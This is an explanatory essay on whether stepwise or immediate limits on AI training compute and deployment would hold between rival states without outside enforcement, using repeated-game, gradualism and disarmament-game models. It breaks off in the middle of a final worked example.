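# Stepwise limits on AI compute and deployment compared with immediate prohibition: which would hold without outside enforcement

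## What a stepwise limit is and when a promise keeps itself

Developers build the leading AI systems by running very large computations on specialised chips. Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run these systems. Proposals to slow or halt AI development often start with compute because chips are expensive physical objects that an inspector can count. A training run is the computation that produces a new model. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Installed compute, by contrast, is the stock of AI chips that a company or country has running, whatever it uses them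 for.

A stepwise limit is a restriction that tightens at announced dates or events. An immediate prohibition applies in full from the day it takes effect. The table shows an invented example of each, for the largest training run the rules would permit.

| From | Stepwise limit | Immediate prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 January 2029 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
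| 1 January 2030 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |

Both schedules end at the same cap, which is also the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, and differ only in how soon they reach it. A developer could train another model of DeepSeek-R1's size until the end of 2029 under the stepwise limit, but would have to stop two years earlier under the prohibition. "Prohibition" here means that the final cap applies at once, and training runs below that cap stay lawful under both schedules. Steps can also follow events instead of dates, as in *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where the minimum gap between a company's major releases grows by two weeks with each release, up to a fixed ceiling.

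A limit can apply to the size of a training run or to several other things. A cap on the number of chips restricts installed compute but not how the owner uses it. A rule on the share of compute given to research restricts how much chip time goes into developing new models, without removing any chips. A rule on release lets a company train any model it likes but restricts when customers get it.

As of early December 2026, no binding limit of these kinds exists between states. Talks between the United States and China have so far produced a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and an understanding that people stay involved in military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Nobody can therefore observe whether states would keep a stepwise limit longer than a prohibition.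 Much of the argument relies on models, whose results are only as reliable as the payoffs their designers chose.

Courts and police enforce domestic law, but a promise between rival states may depend entirely on what each expects the other to do next. An agreement is self-enforcing if, with no outside authority to punish a breach, each party still prefers to keep it at every date, given how the others would respond if it didn't.

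### The restraint game

The standard starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, even though both end up worse off than if neither had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed such puzzles in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that studied game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy.

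A version for AI restraint needs two parties, who may be states or companies. In each period each party picks a level of restraint from 0 to 1, where 0 means building as fast as it can and 1 means keeping fully to the limit. Its payoff for the period is

2 × (the other's restraint) − (its own restraint).

A unit of restraint thus costs the party that exercises it 1, say in lost revenue or military advantage, and brings the other party 2, say in reduced danger and less pressure to hurry. These values are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The four extreme cases look like this, with A's payoff first:

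| | B restrains fully | B does not restrain |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains fully** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not restrain** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B restrains fully, A gets 1 by doing the same and 2 by cheating. If B does not restrain, A gets −1 by restraining alone and 0 by not restraining either. A does better without restraint either way, and so does B, so in a single round both end at 0 when they could have had 1 each. Partial restraint does not solve this, because A gains 0.1 for every 0.1 it cuts from its own restraint, whatever B does. If the two take turns cheating, each alternates between 2 and −1 and averages 0.5, which is less than the 1 it would get from mutual restraint.

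These payoffs are an assumption about AI rivalry. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the leading country would rather pause than race, provided that its rival pauses too, if the harm it expects from an unsafe race is large enough compared with what it would lose by coming second. If both sides met a similar condition, each would do better by showing restraint than by cheating on a restrained partner, so both would keep the promise without being threatened. Most of the dispute between stepwise limits and prohibition concerns the harder case, in which at least one party is tempted to cheat.

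### Repetition and the threat to stop for good

Rivals in AI deal with each other repeatedly, so each can withhold future cooperation if another breaks a promise. How much this threat matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 now if it comes after one period and 0.81 if it comes after two.

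Parties discount future payoffs for several reasons. Ozdaglar's MIT lecture *Repeated Games* (2010) links the discount factor δ to an interest rate r through δ = 1/(1 + r). Magazinnik's MIT lecture, also titled *Repeated Games*, lists impatience, inflation, and the possibility that preferences change or the game ends. Because the game may end, δ can also be read as the chance of another round, with hardly any change to the mathematics. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses this reading. Two players have at least five rounds, and after the fifth and every later round the game stops with probability 0.2, so δ is 0.8 and the average game lasts nine rounds. The experimenters chose this value of δ rather than measuring the patience of any government or company.

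Suppose both parties follow a rule of permanent retaliation, which game theorists call a grim trigger. Each restrains fully until either one breaches, and after that neither ever restrains again. A party considering a breach compares the payoffs it would get over time from breaching with those from continuing to restrain.

- Keeping the promise brings 1 in every period, which is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).
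- Breaching brings 2 now and 0 in every later period, which is worth 2.

Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/2. Ozdaglar derives this threshold from the same four payoffs. At δ = 0.8, keeping the promise yields 5 and breaking it yields 2, so the party keeps it. At δ = 0.4, keeping it yields only about 1.67, so the party cheats. A small breach is worse than a total one at any δ, because it gains less and draws the same retaliation.

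The threat to end restraint for ever after a breach also has to be believable. The injured party would carry it out if it expects the other side to stop restraining too, because each unit of restraint would then lower its payoff by 1 and bring nothing back. A pair of plans that remain each party's best choice at every point, including after a breach, is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Each party's plan has to call for ending restraint after its own breaches as well as the other's. Magazinnik works through a variant in which each side reacts only to the other's breaches. There, a patient victim would rather overlook the first offence, and the promise and the threat are both credible only if δ exactly equals the threshold.

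The discount factor threshold of one half depends on the chosen payoffs. Magazinnik gives the general formula as (c − a)/(c − b), where c is the payoff from cheating on a restrained partner, a is the payoff from mutual restraint and b is the payoff after a breakdown. In the lecture's trade example, the United States and the European Union each get 12 from cheating, 10 from free trade and 4 from a trade war, so the threshold is 1/4. If the payoff from cheating in the restraint game were 5 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 4/5. If a secret lead in AI would be very valuable, c is high.

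### Why steps make no difference yet

The restraint game permits any level between 0 and 1, so it can also represent a stepwise limit. If the parties promise only half restraint, keeping the promise is worth 0.5/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 1, so the threshold for δ is again 1/2. The threshold stays the same because halving the restraint halves both the gain from cheating and the loss that follows.

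With these payoffs, a schedule that climbs from a low level to full restraint is self-enforcing at exactly the same discount factors as an immediate prohibition. Its early steps are easier to keep because the best periods still lie ahead, but at the top step each party faces the same choice as under a prohibition. If the discount factor δ is below 1/2, both parties can foresee that the top step will fail. They then have no future benefit to protect at the step below, so that step fails too, and the same reasoning applies down to the first step. If δ is 1/2 or more, full restraint would have held from the first day.

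This equality depends partly on the assumption that a party's loss rises in a straight line with restraint. Suppose instead that the first bit of restraint adds little to the loss and the last bit adds a lot, so that the loss at level x is x² rather than x. The four payoffs in the table stay the same, but the threshold for a common level x becomes x/2, which is 1/4 for half restraint. Parties too impatient for a full prohibition could then keep a modest limit indefinitely. That limit would be worth having, but they still could not raise it step by step to a full prohibition and keep it there.

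### What the threshold assumes

The derivation assumes that both parties see every past move, which Ozdaglar calls perfect monitoring. If a party breaches in secret, it keeps collecting 2 until its rival notices, and the comparison above no longer applies. For the same reason, a "period" in the game means the time between a breach and the other side's response, not a calendar year.

There must also be later rounds. Suppose both parties know that the game ends after round ten. In round ten they have no future cooperation to protect, so both cheat. They know this in round nine, so they cheat then too, and the same reasoning extends back to round one (backward induction). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument holds even if the parties share only an upper bound on the number of rounds. On this logic, parties have reason to cheat from the start if their agreement has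 a fixed expiry date, or if they are rivals who expect one of them to gain, by a known date, a lead so large that later retaliation no longer matters. But according to the same entry, people who play long games of known length behave much as they do in games of unknown length until the final few rounds, which suggests that the argument requires more mutual certainty about rationality than real players have. Whether governments resemble those players is unknown.

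To retaliate, a party must also be able to reverse its own restraint. A country that has only switched off its chips can switch them back on, but one that has destroyed them has little left to threaten with for some time.

Permanent retaliation is also fragile in practice, because a single mistake, such as a false alarm about a data centre, ends cooperation for good. Magazinnik considers milder rules, under which both sides stop restraining themselves for a set number of periods and then resume. Cooperation survives mistakes better under these rules, but the sides must be more patient. With the payoffs of the restraint game, three periods of retaliation deter cheating only if δ is at least about 0.54, and two periods only if it is at least about 0.62. One period is never enough, because the cheat gains 1 today and loses 1 tomorrow, which counts for less.

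The parties may still race even when the discount factor meets the threshold. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every discount factor, since a party that expects no restraint from the other has no reason to offer any. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham state in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games* that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the one-round equilibrium does. These outcomes include lopsided bargains. If A restrains fully and B only at 0.75, A gets 0.5 per period and B gets 1.25, and both still prefer this to 0. In the model of AI agreements in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), both countries may likewise race even under terms that would make compliance worthwhile. A discount factor above the threshold makes restraint possible, but something else, perhaps negotiation or habit, has to lead the parties to settle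 on it.

### Three positions

Advocates of small steps argue that rivals will accept and keep a slowdown if nobody gives up much at any one moment and everybody can speed up again if one side cheats. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes this kind of slowdown for releases. Advocates of immediate prohibition, including Scher and colleagues, argue that nobody knows which scale of training becomes dangerous, so the strict cap should apply before anyone reaches it. A third view is that neither schedule holds by itself, because rivals benefit from complying only if monitoring reaches a minimum level. *Agreements Have a Clock* derives this minimum, which rises with the temptation to cheat and falls as the time available to respond increases.

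The second and third positions overlap. Scher and colleagues argue for prohibition with enforcement. Verification is a key part of their proposed agreement because the parties do not trust each other, and the agreement also provides for sanctions. They also describe how to get there in stages, and they concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

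## The case for small steps when restraint cannot be undone

Steps and prohibition came out equal in the restraint game because either party could stop restraining itself as soon as the other cheated. But some kinds of restraint, such as destroying chips or publishing a research finding, are irreversible, so a party cannot withdraw them even to punish the other for cheating.

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that parties who distrust each other divide a bargain into small parts. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) credits him as perhaps the first to see that irreversible cooperation has to be gradual. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 clusters of chips and promise to destroy them all. If both must do so on one day, a country that holds back keeps all its clusters while its rival has none. If each must destroy ten a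 month, a country that holds back in the first month gains a ten-cluster advantage, and its rival then stops and keeps its remaining 990.

### The only threat left

In each period of Lockwood and Thomas's model, two parties simultaneously choose their levels of cooperation, then see each other's choice. As in the restraint game, a party's payoff falls when it raises its own level and grows when the other party raises its level. The new rule is that neither party can ever lower its level.

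When restraint cannot be undone, a party cannot withdraw the limits it has already accepted, so the worst it can do after a breach is refuse to go any further. The threat is credible because each further step would hurt the injured party and bring it nothing in return. After a breach, then, both sides stay where they are for good. A party that means to cheat does best by skipping the current step entirely, since taking half of it would mean giving up more and would draw the same response.

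A schedule is therefore self-enforcing if, at every date, going on is worth at least as much as skipping the step and staying put. Write cₜ for the level that both parties should reach in period t, and u(own level, other's level) for a party's payoff. Lockwood and Thomas's condition is

u(cₜ₋₁, cₜ)/(1 − δ) ≤ u(cₜ, cₜ) + δu(cₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁) + δ²u(cₜ₊₂, cₜ₊₂) + …

The left side is what the cheat gets for ever: its own old level and the other's new one.

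An immediate prohibition fails this test. In the restraint game, each unit of restraint lowers a party's own payoff by 1 and raises the other party's by 2. If both agree to go from 0 to 1 in one step but A stays at 0, A gets 2 in every period because B cannot undo its restraint. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, that is worth 20 to A, while keeping the promise is worth 10. More patience doesn't help, because 2/(1 − δ) is larger than 1/(1 − δ) at every δ.

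### A schedule that holds

Let sₜ be the size of step t. A step costs the party that takes it sₜ in that period and every later one, and brings the other party 2sₜ over the same time. A party that refuses step t saves the cost of that step and of all its own later steps. It still receives the other's step t, because both move at once, but it loses the other's later steps. Refusing does not pay if

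sₜ + δsₜ₊₁ + δ²sₜ₊₂ + … ≤ 2(δsₜ₊₁ + δ²sₜ₊₂ + …),

which simplifies to

sₜ ≤ δsₜ₊₁ + δ²sₜ₊₂ + …

No step can be larger than the discounted sum of all later steps. In the fastest schedule, every step equals that sum. If sₜ is the step at date t and δ is the discount factor, the first term of the sum is δsₜ₊₁, and the remaining terms add up to another δsₜ₊₁. So sₜ = 2δsₜ₊₁, and each step is the previous one divided by 2δ. At δ = 0.9, the divisor is 1.8. For the steps to add up to full restraint, the first must be 1 − 1/1.8, or about 0.44.

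| Period | Step | Level reached | Value of going on | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 8.89 | 8.89 |
| 2 | 0.247 | 0.691 | 9.38 | 9.38 |
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.829 | 9.66 | 9.66 |
| 4 | 0.076 | 0.905 | 9.81 | 9.81 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.947 | 9.89 | 9.89 |

This agrees with Lockwood and Thomas's formula, in which the fastest path is (1 − aᵗ) times the best common level when payoffs rise in a straight line up to that level. Here the best common level is 1, and a, the loss from a unit of cooperation divided by δ times the gain from it, is 1/(0.9 × 2). They also prove that no self-enforcing schedule in which both parties move together is ever ahead of this one.

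At every date in the table, cheating and continuing are worth the same, so the parties have no reason to prefer either. Continuing is strictly better at every date under a slightly slower schedule, in which the first step is 0.4 and each later step is 0.6 times the one before.

The fastest schedule requires each country to destroy about 44% of its remaining chips in every period. The steps start large and shrink, unlike those of a schedule that starts small because the parties are still finding out whether to trust each other. Because of the delay, the whole path is worth 8.89 to each party at the start, compared with 10 for full restraint from the first day.

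Lockwood and Thomas point out that this loss disappears as the periods become shorter. If the parties could observe and respond to each other twice as often, the discount factor for each half-length period would be about 0.95, and the first step could be 0.47. By the time the slower schedule reached 0.69, the faster one would be at 0.85. The safe pace of irreversible restraint therefore depends on how quickly each side can confirm that the other has taken its step.

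Small steps do not help impatient parties here. The steps shrink only if δ exceeds 1/2, practically the same threshold as for reversible restraint. Lockwood and Thomas find that the parties cannot sustain any cooperation when δ is 1/2 or lower. Dividing the bargain into small steps makes up for the lost power to retaliate, but only between parties patient enough to have kept a reversible prohibition.

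### Why a known last step fails

The schedule in the table never quite reaches 1, whereas a treaty would more likely set a date by which everything must be gone. If the two parties agree on four equal steps of 0.25, a party that refuses the fourth saves 0.25 in every period from then on, and the other has no further step to withhold. Both therefore refuse, and by backward induction the three earlier steps fail as well. Lockwood and Thomas prove more generally that a self-enforcing path that rises at all keeps rising without ever reaching its limit.

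The practical damage may be small, because after ten periods the path in the table has less than 0.3% of the distance left, and governments might well ignore a gain of that size. But chips come in whole units. A country that began with 1,000 clusters and destroyed 44% of the remainder each period would have about one left after twelve periods, and the next step would clearly be the last.

The missing fraction matters much more if the main benefit arrives only on completion. Lockwood and Thomas give an example in which each party loses 0.5 per unit of its own cooperation. Its benefit from the other party's cooperation rises steadily towards 1, then jumps to 2 when that cooperation is complete. The jump never happens, however patient the parties are. Their average payoff approaches 0.5 per period, though full cooperation would give them 1.5. AI might have similar payoffs if a single surviving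 cluster were enough to train a dangerous model. Destroying 99% of the world's large clusters would then provide little of the safety the bargain was meant to achieve, and small irreversible steps would be a poor way to pursue it.

### When the last bit of restraint costs the most

The argument so far assumes that each unit of restraint is an equal burden. But a company might find it easy to give up its least useful training runs and very hard to give up its best ones. Lockwood and Thomas show that when payoffs change smoothly, irreversible cooperation stops short of the efficient level for every δ below 1. Near that level, a further joint step brings almost no net gain, but a party would still gain substantially by skipping its own share. Restraint therefore levels off where the ratio of what a party gives up in a small extra joint step to what it gains from that step equals δ, whereas reaching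 the efficient level would require continuing until the ratio is 1.

If restraint at level x in the restraint game lowers a party's own payoff by x² instead of x, the game matches an example that Lockwood and Thomas work through, apart from a doubling of all payoffs. The efficient level is still 1, but irreversible restraint rises only towards δ. At δ = 0.8, their simulation starts with a step of 0.4 and approaches 0.8. At δ = 0.9, the first step is 0.45, and after ten periods the parties have reached only about 0.78.

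The parties can sustain more restraint when it is reversible. With this cost, the threshold for a common level x is x/2, as the first section noted, so x can be as high as 2δ, up to the maximum of 1. Suppose δ is 0.4 and an agreement prescribes levels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. At 0.6, keeping the promise for good is worth 1.4 and breaking it is worth 1.2. At 0.8, both are worth 1.6. At 1, keeping it is worth about 1.67 and breaking it is worth 2, so the parties keep to the earlier steps but break the last.

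But the parties keep the early steps only if they expect the 0.8 limit to survive the failure of the final step. If they expect that failure to end all restraint, they have no future restraint to protect by keeping to 0.8, so that limit fails, and then the earlier steps do too. Negotiators who doubt that the parties will accept the final step would do better to leave it out, or to state in advance that the previous limit stays in force if the final step is rejected.

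The next table gives the highest common level that the parties can sustain in each case.

| Cost of restraint x | δ | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 0.9 | 1, from the first day | approaches 1 |
| x² | 0.4 | 0.8, from the first day | approaches 0.4 |
| x² | 0.9 | 1, from the first day | approaches 0.9 |

If restraint is reversible, the parties gain nothing by moving in steps, because they can start on the first day with the highest level of restraint they are able to keep. If restraint becomes more burdensome, that is a reason to choose a weaker final limit rather than to phase one in.

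*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 1999), a working paper that preceded the article, applies an earlier version of the theory to an industry in decline. Two firms face a permanent fall in demand. Both would profit if both scrapped some capacity, but each would rather let the other do it, and neither can restore what it has scrapped. Their capacity falls gradually towards 4/(3 + δ) times the level that would maximise their joint profit, so it always stays too high. If that level fell from 25 units per firm to 20, firms with a δ of 0.9 would approach 20.5 units and firms with a δ of 0.5 would approach 22.9, so more patient firms come closer to the best outcome. The result follows from assumptions about demand and costs, not from observation of a real industry. Idle factories also carry no risk that a rival will use them to gain a decisive lead, as idle AI compute might.

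### Restraint that a party can partly take back

Few restraints are wholly irreversible, since a country that destroys its chips can buy or build new ones over time. In the 1999 working paper, Lockwood and Thomas let each party withdraw up to a fixed share of its cooperation in every period. A party that cheats can then gain more by also backing out of earlier steps, but the victim can also withdraw more in reply. For payoffs like those of the restraint game, the second effect is stronger, so the parties do better the more they can withdraw, up to the point where they can cooperate fully from the first day. If δ is above the threshold, even slight reversibility lets them complete the schedule in finite time, so a last step no longer has to make the schedule fail.

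In the restraint game at δ = 0.9, a jump to full restraint becomes self-enforcing once each party can take back a ninth of its remaining restraint per period. Suppose B restrains fully and A does not restrain at all. A receives 2 in the first period and, as B takes back its restraint, 8/9 of the previous amount in each later period. Discounted at 0.9, these payoffs add up to 10, the same as A would get by keeping the promise. If B can take back its restraint faster than this, A loses by cheating.

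In these models, destruction makes the agreement harder to keep because it is permanent. Negotiators may still regard it as the most serious form of restraint, since the other side can be sure that it will last.

Governments sometimes phase in restraint that they could easily reverse, as Lockwood and Thomas note of tariff cuts. According to the explanation they report from trade economics, the first cuts change the economy in ways that make later cheating less attractive. In one model, workers who leave a protected industry lose the skills that made them productive there, so the country has less to gain from restoring protection. Similar effects could occur in AI if, for example, a laboratory that stopped training large models lost the engineers who knew how to do it. Early steps would then make later ones easier to keep, but only to the extent that such losses reduced the value of racing.

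### Giving up options in turn

In Lockwood and Thomas's model, the parties raise a level together. In *Disarmament Games*, the computer scientists Deng and Conitzer (2017) instead have two players take turns permanently giving up options. When one player declines to give up more, they play the game that remains. In the paper's first example, players A and B each choose between cooperating, defecting and a third option called Painful.

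| What the two players choose | What they get |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each |
| One defects, the other cooperates | 4 for the defector, nothing for the cooperator |
| Both defect | 1 each |
| One chooses Painful, the other cooperates | Nothing for the first, 0.1 for the cooperator |
| One chooses Painful, the other defects | 0.5 each |
| Both choose Painful | Nothing for either |

Without disarmament, both players defect and get 1. Suppose A first gives up the option to defect. If B keeps that option and uses it, A's best response is to play Painful, which leaves both with 0.5. B therefore prefers to give up defecting as well. Cooperating is then the best choice for each player, whatever the other does, and both get 3.

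The sequence works because A gives up the tempting option but keeps the Painful one to use if the other player refuses. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no Painful option, so a player who gave up defecting would be exploited, and neither player would go first.

Partial disarmament can replace the missing threat. Deng and Conitzer let players of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma gradually lower the maximum probability with which they may defect. They suggest that this maximum could also represent the share of a player's resources that goes into defecting. If the players knew which step was last, the earlier steps would again fail, so Deng and Conitzer add a random draw after each move that may end the disarmament. If the chance of ending is 10% each time, a player may cut its maximum to no less than about 37% of the previous value in one move. A schedule for AI restraint could likewise leave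 the number of rounds open.

*Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) replaces abstract options with weapons. In one example, a player who uses the single available weapon gains 1 and the opponent loses 2. This is the restraint game with 1 subtracted from every payoff. Disarmament fails if the players can only scrap the weapon whole, but if they can scrap it in parts, they can take turns halving what they have left and get as close to full disarmament as they like.

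Lockwood and Thomas's formula gives halving for players who do not discount the future, since 1/(2δ) is then 1/2. The players in the disarmament game have no reason to discount, because they receive their payoffs once, after disarmament ends. A cut of exactly half leaves the second player indifferent between stopping and continuing, and a slightly smaller cut makes continuing the better choice.

The players can disarm completely in three moves if each also has a second weapon that lowers the opponent's payoff by 2 when used and leaves its owner's unchanged. The first player gives up the profitable weapon but keeps the second one. The other player then gives up both of its weapons, because the first could otherwise strike back. The first player then gives up its remaining weapon. Deng and Conitzer's stricter version of the analysis excludes any threat that would hurt the party carrying it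 out. Many threats in AI policy could be excluded for this reason, such as a government's threat to resume training that it considers dangerous to its own population.

Deng and Conitzer prove that when weapons are divisible, gradual disarmament can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone. When weapons are indivisible, deciding whether a suitable sequence of steps exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) reaches a similar result for the related question of whether players can give up some set of options and be certain that all of them end up better off. These hardness results concern the worst case as the number of options grows, so they do not show that a treaty covering a handful of facilities would be hard to design.

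The theory has more serious gaps when applied to AI. It assumes that each player sees exactly what the other has given up and that nobody can rearm. Deng and Conitzer leave cases without these assumptions to future research. Refusing to disarm also remains an equilibrium in all these games, so a workable sequence does not guarantee that anyone will begin it.

### Which AI restraints can be undone

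None of these models was built for AI. To apply them, we have to ask whether a party could withdraw each kind of restraint in response to a breach.

| Restraint | How a party could withdraw it | Case for small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of training runs | Start a larger run | None from irreversibility |
| Chips switched off but intact | Switch them on | None from irreversibility |
| Delay before releasing a model | Release the next model sooner | Weak, though lost time does not return |
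| Destroyed chips | Buy or build replacements | Strong if replacement is slow |
| Published research findings | Impossible | Strong if the findings can be divided |

The cap in the first section's invented schedule belongs in the top row. It governs how owners use their chips, so a government that discovered a breach could permit larger runs the next day. Schelling's argument therefore gives no reason to phase such a cap in over several years.

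The argument applies less well to destroyed chips if they can be replaced. A country with its own chip factories could rebuild part of its stock in each period and might be able to accept a large first step. A country that relies on imports might never recover if its suppliers refused to sell, so it has more reason to insist on small steps. Two countries with the same number of chips could therefore need different schedules. Lockwood and Thomas's models treat the parties as identical, so they do not show how to design such schedules.

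Publishing a finding is restraint in this sense when the company gives up a private advantage that helps its rivals, as a method for making models safer might. Companies could exchange such findings in instalments, but a single decisive result resembles Deng and Conitzer's indivisible weapon, because the company that publishes first has nothing left to withhold.

Combining the two kinds of restraint avoids much of the delay. Suppose both parties switch off all the chips covered by their agreement on the first day and then destroy them in steps. In the restraint game at δ = 0.9, this arrangement holds if destruction follows the path worked out above, with 44% gone after the first period and 69% after the second. Suppose A refuses the first step of destruction and turns its chips back on, gaining 2 in that period. B then switches its intact chips back on, so from then on A receives only 0.89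 per period, from the chips that B has destroyed. A's total is again 10, the same as if it had kept the promise. The prohibition on use can therefore apply in full at once, and only the destruction has to be gradual. The calculation assumes that a destroyed chip is no worse for its owner than an idle one, and that each side can see at once when the other's chips are running.

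## The case for small steps as a way to learn and to build inspection

In the models so far, each party knows what the other would gain by cheating. In practice, a government or company may sign a limit on AI intending to keep it, or it may sign so that its rivals slow down while it prepares a breakout. A breakout is a breach, usually secret at first, meant to gain a capability lead before others can respond. Small steps can help a party find out which kind of partner it has, even if either side could reverse every step overnight.

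Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other's motives and raise the stakes of their relationship over time. In a grant summary, Watson applies the idea to arms treaties. If two countries quickly made a huge agreement and one cheated, the result would be disastrous for the one that followed through. If the agreement starts small, a country with no interest in lasting cooperation may cheat early, when the other has little to lose.

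### A test with two kinds of partner

Suppose A signs an agreement with B, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. The values in this example are invented. While both keep to a level of restraint x, each gets x per period, so permanent full restraint (x = 1) is worth 10 to each. If B breaches at level x, the agreement ends and A loses 12x because B now has a lead. A faithful B would gain only 2x from a breach, so it never breaches. A cheating B would gain 15x, so the prospect of future cooperation can't deter it indefinitely. A thinks B is equally likely to be either kind.

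If full restraint applies from the first day, a cheat breaches at once. A has an even chance of gaining 10 with a faithful partner or losing 12 to a cheat, so its expected payoff from signing is −1 and it does better not to sign. Now suppose a trial period at a level of 0.1 comes before full restraint. If B is a cheat and breaches during the trial, A loses only 1.2. If B passes, A can move to full restraint with a faithful partner. The trial raises A's expected payoff from signing to 3.95.

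In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), Watson finds that partners who mean to comply can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first, provided they can set the starting stakes low enough. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, show that if partners can choose only full stakes or none, cooperation fails when trustworthy partners are rare enough.

### The patient cheat

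The trial works only if the cheat breaches during it. B gains 1.5 by breaching then. If it instead complies for one period and breaches under full restraint, it gets 0.1 now and 15 a period later, which together are worth 13.6 today. B therefore waits unless it values the next period at less than about a tenth of the present one. If B waits, A learns nothing from the trial, and A's expected payoff falls to −0.8.

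Hua and Watson answer this by raising the stakes so slowly that a cheat gains nothing by waiting. If cheating gains g per unit of restraint, each level can be at most (g − 1)/(δg) times the previous one. In the example, that ratio is 14/13.5, so restraint can rise by about 3.7% per period. An agreement that starts at 0.4 then needs 26 further periods to reach full restraint.

| Schedule | What the cheat does | A's expected payoff |
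|---|---|---|
| Full restraint from the first day | Breaches at once | −1 |
| One period at 0.1, then full restraint | Breaches in the trial, if very impatient | 3.95 |
| One period at 0.1, then full restraint | Waits for full restraint, if patient | −0.8 |
| Start at 0.4, rise by 3.7% per period | Breaches at once | 0.42 |

The slow schedule makes the agreement worth signing, but only by a small margin. The level could rise faster against a greedier cheat, who loses more by waiting, but never by more than 11% per period at this discount factor.

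A slow schedule also tempts both parties to abandon it. Once B has complied in the first period, A can conclude that B is faithful, and both would like to skip the remaining steps. But if a cheat expects them to skip ahead, it will comply in the first period and wait for the higher stakes. Hua and Watson therefore look for schedules that the party setting the stakes would never want to revise. Under such schedules, cheats drop out one after another, the most tempted first, and the stakes reach their maximum only when all have gone. In one of their worked cases, the starting level falls from about 0.30 to 0.17 of the maximum when the share of trustworthy partners falls from a third to a fifth, and the climb takes longer. An AI agreement would have the same problem if a few years of clean inspections led governments to bring the later limits forward.

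Laboratory experiments give some support to starting small. Hua and Watson cite one by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, in which players who could choose the stakes of a two-round prisoner's dilemma achieved cooperation by keeping the stakes low in the first round. In another, by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, players who knew very little about each other's motives built trust when they could raise the stakes gradually. Neither experiment involved a government that could spend years preparing to break out of an agreement.

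The theory also assumes that a breach gains little while the limits require little restraint. In AI, the value of a lead might grow as the technology improves, whatever the agreed limit. In the example, if that value grew by more than 3.7% per period, a patient cheat would wait to breach even if the limit never tightened. The models also assume that every breach is detected. If a party secretly breaks a modest early limit, the others don't learn that it cheats.

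Trust can grow without a test if a partner has had chances to leave and has stayed. *Gradual Cooperation in the Existence of Outside Options* (Furusawa and Kawakami, 2006) gives the example of firms that cooperate on prices while competing in research. A firm that makes a drastic breakthrough leaves, but only some firms have any prospect of one, and their partners do not know which. Suppose a partner seems equally likely to be either kind, and a firm with such prospects has a 20% chance of a breakthrough each period. After ten periods without a departure, the other firm can be 90% confident that its partner has no such prospects. The firms cooperate more as that confidence grows. The inference works because breakthroughs arrive at random and firms leave as soon as they have one. Staying is much weaker evidence about a partner that can choose when to cheat.

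### Costly signals paid in instalments

A party might instead try to prove its intentions by accepting costs over many years. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option, taken from the researcher Quek, is an instalment cost, a future cost that a state will bear whatever it does later. For example, a state that builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend its host pays for construction at once and for maintenance in instalments.

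To outside observers, compliance with a stepwise limit looks like an instalment cost, since a party gives up some revenue or military advantage in each period. Unlike a true instalment cost, this loss ends if the party breaches the limit. Others can learn about a party's aims from either only if a party with aggressive aims is less willing to accept the loss.

Patell and Guest argue that such a party would be willing to make these sacrifices. A state that expects AI to give it a lead so decisive that later retaliation would not matter has a strong reason to make sacrifices now, appear restrained, and exploit the lead once it arrives. Sacrifices that seem heavy today may also look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. A long record of making them does not show what a future government will want, because leaders change and their aims may change as dominance comes within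 reach.

They see more promise in costs that a state recovers by keeping its commitment, such as assets held in escrow. This gives even an aggressive state a reason to comply, but the deposit would have to be worth more to it than the lead it could gain by breaking the commitment.

### When changing course is expensive

Gradual steps can help even when the parties have no doubts about each other. Furusawa and Lai (1999), in *Adjustment costs and gradual trade liberalization*, study two large countries that lower their trade barriers. Each cut shrinks the industries that compete with imports, and every worker who moves to another industry bears a fixed cost. The most cooperative path the countries can sustain without outside enforcement is then generally gradual.

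A similar result appears in the restraint game if a player loses a one-time payoff of 1 for each unit by which it raises or lowers its restraint. An AI company might face such a loss when it moves engineers and chips from training new models to serving customers. Let the discount factor be 0.6, so full restraint would hold from the first day if adjustment caused no loss.

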